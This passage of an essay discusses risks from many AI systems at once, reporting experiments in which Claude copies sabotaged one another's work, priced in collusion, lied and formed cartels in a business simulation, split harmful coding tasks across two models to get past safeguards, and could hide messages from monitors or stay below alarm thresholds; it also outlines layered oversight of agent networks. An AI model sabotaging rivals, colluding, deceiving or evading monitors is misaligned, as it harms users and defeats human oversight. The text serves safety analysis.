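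Better communication alone will not resolve conflicts of interest. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one program and instructed each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language, but did not mention the other copies. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

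The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended in a forced lockout or never settled. That is encouraging, but Anthropic also found that agents from the Mythos family often locked out their rivals before making peace. A truce after two hours of sabotage does little for anyone who needed the program to work in the meantime. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about similar harm on a far larger scale, with humanity becoming a "civilian casualty" of AI warfare. They concede that if lasting conflict were likely enough, people might be safer taking a one-time gamble on a single system.

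AI systems that cooperate with one another can harm people too. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Hammond and colleagues describe a real case with much simpler software. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in places with only two competitors. Rivals therefore can't be relied on to check one another if they would all profit from cooperating at the public's expense.

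Competition can also favour misaligned systems. Suppose aligned AGIs increase their resources by 20 per cent a year, and misaligned ones by 30 per cent because they spend nothing on safety checks or on helping people. If the aligned AGIs start with 10 per cent of all resources, they will have less than 5 per cent after ten years. Tomašev and colleagues describe a commercial version of this problem, in which safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive, so customers choose careless ones.

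Training for competition may have a similar effect on a single model. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and run a business, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a business simulation with other agents. The behaviour disappeared from a later model when Anthropic left out that training. So developers can sometimes reverse the effect, but a company has less reason to do so if the ruthless version makes more money.

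This objection also applies to a race to build one dominant system. Developers who expect a single winner have a reason to skimp on safety too, perhaps a stronger one, because coming second would be worth almost nothing. But their race would end when someone wins, while competition among several lasting systems could keep weakening safety for as long as they exist.

### Losing power to many systems at once

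People could lose control of the future without any system seizing it. If one shipping company let AI set its prices, choose its routes and negotiate its contracts, its competitors would have to do the same or lose business, and so would the banks, insurers and ports that deal with them. Every step would be voluntary, and every system might do what its owner asked. Yet after a few years nobody could take the decisions back, because people would be too slow to make them and would no longer know how.

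Hammond and colleagues attribute related arguments to the AI researcher Andrew Critch and his co-authors, who analyse catastrophic risk in terms of what people delegate to AI and who is responsible for it. They conclude that making each AI loyal to its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge, since two armies with perfectly obedient AI can still fight a war.

In the shipping example, an aligned minority would not help much, because the loss of control does not come from misaligned systems. Switching off one system would not help either, since a competitor's would take over its customers. But the loss of control would be slow enough for people to notice, and laws could keep certain decisions in human hands as long as governments enforced them on every company. With a single misaligned superintelligence, people might not have time to notice and respond.

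### Testing one model or overseeing a network

People who think a single system would be safer may still doubt, as Hibbard does, that anyone could enforce one. A single dominant system and a group of systems call for different precautions. If the first AGI will dominate, safety depends almost entirely on testing it before release, because it may be impossible to correct later. If there will be many AGIs, developers still have to test each one, but testing them individually will miss anything they do only in groups.

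An experiment described by Hammond and colleagues shows that two AI models can each seem safe when tested alone but be harmful when used together. Researchers asked AI models to write code with security holes. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but harmless parts of the work to the first model and the harmful parts to the second, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

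Developers have been slow to test for this. In August 2026, Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent tests in the safety reports that companies publish with their models. One was a few basic tests in the report for Claude Opus 5, and the other was the business simulation in which Claude had formed cartels.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for networks of agents, designed so that one layer can catch what another misses.

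| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules by which agents deal with one another | Controlled links to the outside world, automatic halts, identities tied to legal owners |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep out agents that don't meet minimum standards | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, a separate enclosure for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect new kinds of failure while the network runs | Independent human overseers, simulated attacks, searches for tightly connected groups of agents |
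| Regulation | Hold owners responsible and limit concentrations of power | Legal liability, insurance, taxes on excessive computing power, international standards |

The layers might work together against cheating agents like Vaid's. Under the market rules, the network would accept code only after it passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. Entry standards would favour models that report faulty tests. If a cheat still got through, monitors could detect the sudden rise in success and halt the work, and the owner would be liable for any harm.

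The market rules could also make bad behaviour expensive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. If cheating earns an agent $100 whether or not anyone notices, and overseers catch one cheat in five, the deposit must be more than $500 for cheating to lose money on average.

The proposal depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses one attack in five, about one in 600 gets past them all. If the same attacks get past every layer, one in five gets through. Anderson therefore recommends that the AI monitoring a group of agents come from a different model family, so that the monitor and the agents are less likely to fail together.

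People would probably be the weakest part of the system. Tomašev and colleagues want human approval for actions with serious consequences, but recognise that a network of agents could produce more requests than anyone could read, or that the agents could manipulate the people reading them. Agents might also learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger an alarm, so overseers would have to keep some thresholds secret and change them.

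The rules also need someone with the authority to enforce them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a company, a government or the network itself might capture the central machinery and turn it against everyone else. Relying on that machinery to keep AGIs in check would therefore recreate some of the danger of a single system. Many of the measures also don't exist yet in usable form, and an open-weight model running on private computers could stay outside the network.

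Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can monitor messages between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's internal reasoning. That advantage would shrink if agents hid messages in ordinary-looking text, which Hammond and colleagues report AI agents can already do.
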